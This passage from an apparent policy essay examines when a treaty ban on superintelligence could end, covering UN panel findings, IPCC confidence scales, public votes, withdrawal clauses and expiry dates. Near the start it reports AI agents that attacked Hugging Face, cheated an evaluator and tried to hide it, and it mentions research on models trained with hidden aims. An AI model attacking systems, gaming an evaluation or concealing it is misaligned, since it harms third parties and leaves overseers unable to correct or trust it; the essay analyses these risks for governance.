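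The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that the panel do more, through a working group that would agree on a definition of risk and provide possible thresholds for judging it. A panel with that job could have helped write the test for ending a ban.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on 21 September 2026. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his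 view, all three came together that summer in a real system.

The panel's page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel concluded that stopping them does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It makes no recommendations, although Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported it as a UN call for a comprehensive review of the technology.

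Researchers who have solved the alignment problems of one generation of models cannot assume that the next will be easier, according to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Making an ordinary system more competent often reduces its errors, but if a system has the wrong goal, better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour. This is directly relevant to deciding when to end a ban.

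The Statement's first condition has not yet been met. When the preliminary report came out, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. The preliminary report also describes an "evidence dilemma", which The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* explains as the danger that evidence will come too late for governments to act on it. A ban that held would ease this dilemma, because researchers could collect evidence while nobody built the dangerous system.

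### How the climate panel reports agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses more formal terms for consensus than "broad scientific consensus". It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "very likely" for at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" for at least 99 per cent.

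Assessing evidence and agreement separately would be useful for AI, since researchers might agree that a method works mainly because they have all read the same few experiments. A treaty could require both robust evidence and high agreement before the ban ends. But the IPCC's probability terms are much too coarse. If experts were "virtually certain" that a superintelligence was safe, the chance of disaster could still be 1 per cent, which is ten times the 0.1 per cent limit.

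Maria Ressa, the other co-chair of the UN's AI panel, said the panel required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding in its preliminary report, The National reported. This requirement makes each warning harder to dismiss. But a body deciding on a ban would also need to hear credible warnings that most experts rejected, so the panel would have to report those too.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This makes it harder for them to disown the findings later, but it also gives each government a chance to weaken the wording. Under an AI agreement, governments that wanted to resume development could push to change "medium confidence" that it is safe to "high confidence". It would be safer to let scientists publish their findings first and have governments vote separately on what to do about them.

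Agreement also takes time. In 1995 the IPCC reported that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. It did not call human influence "unequivocal" until 2021, even though scientists had measured the climate itself for decades. Researchers studying superintelligence under a ban could measure only weaker systems.

### Whether the ban would block the research

Researchers can establish a record of solving alignment problems only if someone can check their answers, and contests could supply such problems. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams did, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A treaty could require many such contests and have independent researchers train the hidden aims into the models.

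If a method succeeded in 20 out of 20 contests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The contests would also show only that the method works on models like the ones tested. Testing it on more capable models would require training them, which the ban forbids.

Some useful research might be illegal. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, partly to make models do what people want. The technique also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Under the MIRI draft's research rules, officials might restrict a similar discovery because it made general models more capable, even if it also made them safer.

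Another objection is that advanced AI could do much of the alignment research itself, so banning it would delay the solution. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. AI systems might become dangerous before they are capable enough to solve the problem, and people would also need good reason to trust the systems' work.

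One option would be to let the monitored project raise the training limit in small steps. Before each step, researchers would predict how the new model would behave, and the project could take the next step only if those predictions proved accurate. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in 3-fold steps would take seven steps, or seven years at one step a year. Existing models have passed 10^25 FLOP, so the first two steps would stay within a fairly familiar range. But nobody knows at which step the danger would begin, and accurate predictions about five models would not prove that the sixth was safe.

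### Measuring public support

Scientists can estimate the risk, but they have no special right to accept it for everyone else. The Statement's second condition gives the public a say but doesn't specify how to measure public support.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Every voter has a direct say | A recent accident or an unpopular government can decide the result |
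| Vote in a legislature | Members can question experts and attach conditions | Party loyalty and lobbying can outweigh public opinion |
| Survey | Researchers can repeat it cheaply in many countries | Answers depend on the wording, and many people may know little about the subject |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly chosen people hear the evidence before deciding | The group is small, and the organisers choose the witnesses |

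Timing can strongly affect the result of a referendum. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, about 94 per cent of Italian voters opposed bringing back nuclear power. A vote on AI held just after a medical breakthrough could swing just as far in favour of the technology.

Surveys can measure public opinion without the drama of a single vote. When the Future of Life Institute released its Statement, it also published a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults agreed with its position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The poll measured support for a ban but did not show what evidence would persuade them to end it.

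A citizens' assembly can examine that question. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on abortion, and 64 per cent of the members who voted supported access without restriction as to reason. A year later, 66 per cent of voters in a referendum chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The close match is encouraging, but even a random sample of 99 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and it would be hard to make such a group represent the whole world.

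The treaty would also need to define "strong" before anyone voted. In 2005, nearly 58 per cent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system recommended by a citizens' assembly. The government had required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. A high threshold seems reasonable for a decision that cannot be reversed, but a government that chose it after seeing the polls would appear to be rigging the result.

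A worldwide test would be hardest to run in countries without free elections. China holds no national referendums, and its legislature almost never rejects what the leadership proposes. People there may also hesitate to tell pollsters what they really think of a government project. A workable compromise might use citizens' assemblies to prepare the question, require votes in national legislatures, and check the results against independent surveys where possible. Even then, people in China, one of the two countries with the most power over the decision, might have no free way to refuse.

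### How the ban could end in law

The MIRI draft treaty has unlimited duration, but Article XIV lets the council amend it by consensus. The alignment record and the other conditions appear only in the authors' explanation. The United States and China could therefore end the ban without any finding that superintelligence is safe. They could also relax it without a formal amendment, by allowing the technical body to raise the training limits.

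The review conference, held every three years, can assess how the treaty is working but cannot amend it. Suppose that after 20 years every scientific body agreed that a method worked, and legislatures around the world voted to proceed. China could still keep the ban in place if it believed that American companies would benefit most. The United States could do the same.

Under Article XV, a government may withdraw without the others' agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its country's supreme interests and gives 12 months' notice. During that year it must let the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, and it must give up or disable its large groups of chips. A small country would probably have to comply. It is much less clear who could make the United States or China do so, and Article XV has no rules for how a council of two would function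 with one member. If either left, the other would have little reason to keep limiting itself, so one government's decision could end the ban for everyone.

Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving the agreement may be too easy. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These barriers would make withdrawal more damaging for the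 country that left, but would also give rivals a way to disable an economy that had come to depend on AI.

Commercial whaling has had both problems. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend it and to reassess whale stocks by 1990. The commission's scientists developed a cautious way to calculate safe catches and unanimously recommended it. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to set commercial catches. Ending the suspension takes three-quarters of the votes, and many governments oppose whaling on ethical grounds or doubt that anyone could police it. Japan last tried to end the suspension in 2018 and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

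Opponents of whaling can fairly reply that safe catches were never the only issue, and opponents of superintelligence could argue something similar. A treaty should therefore state in advance whether a finding of safety would oblige governments to end the ban or only permit them to. An obligation would prevent a government from adding new conditions after a finding of safety, but it would also give enormous power to whoever made the finding.

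### An expiry date

A treaty could avoid permanent deadlock by ending on a fixed date unless its members renewed it. Governments that doubt the danger might find a 10-year ban easier to sign. Supporters would have to justify the ban again with current evidence, which is reasonable because monitoring researchers and computers is a serious intrusion. An expiry date would also prevent the two founders from keeping their emergency powers just because nobody acted to end them.

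The main objection is that a date chosen today is unrelated to when the problem will be solved. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but also be too short. As the date approached, each government would have a reason to collect chips and prepare a training run in case the other refused to renew. A government could also demand an unrelated concession in exchange for renewing. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension. It expired in February 2026, although both countries still had thousands of warheads.

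The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a safer kind of deadline. Its members had to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they made it permanent, and countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain new commitments on disarmament and a stronger review process. An AI treaty could similarly require a decision on the ban every 10 years and keep the ban in force in the meantime, so that there would be no date on which everyone was free to race.

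Keeping a ban has risks too, because a secret project could succeed or a major power could leave. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against that of ending the ban and building superintelligence themselves. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if governments lift the ban now, and s the chance if they lift it a year later. Let c be the chance that the ban collapses during that year, and q the chance of catastrophe if it does. Leaving aside the benefits of having the technology sooner, waiting is safer if

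(1 − c) × s + c × q < r.

Suppose r is 10 per cent, q is 50 per cent and the ban has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Waiting is worthwhile only if a year's research would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to below about 8.8 per cent. If the chance of collapse rose to 10 per cent, research would have to bring the risk below about 5.6 per cent. A long ban is therefore easiest to justify while safety research is advancing quickly and inspectors can still detect cheating. If research stalled and verification weakened, governments might have to consider ending the ban before they had met their own conditions. Improving verification would be safer, if they could still do it.
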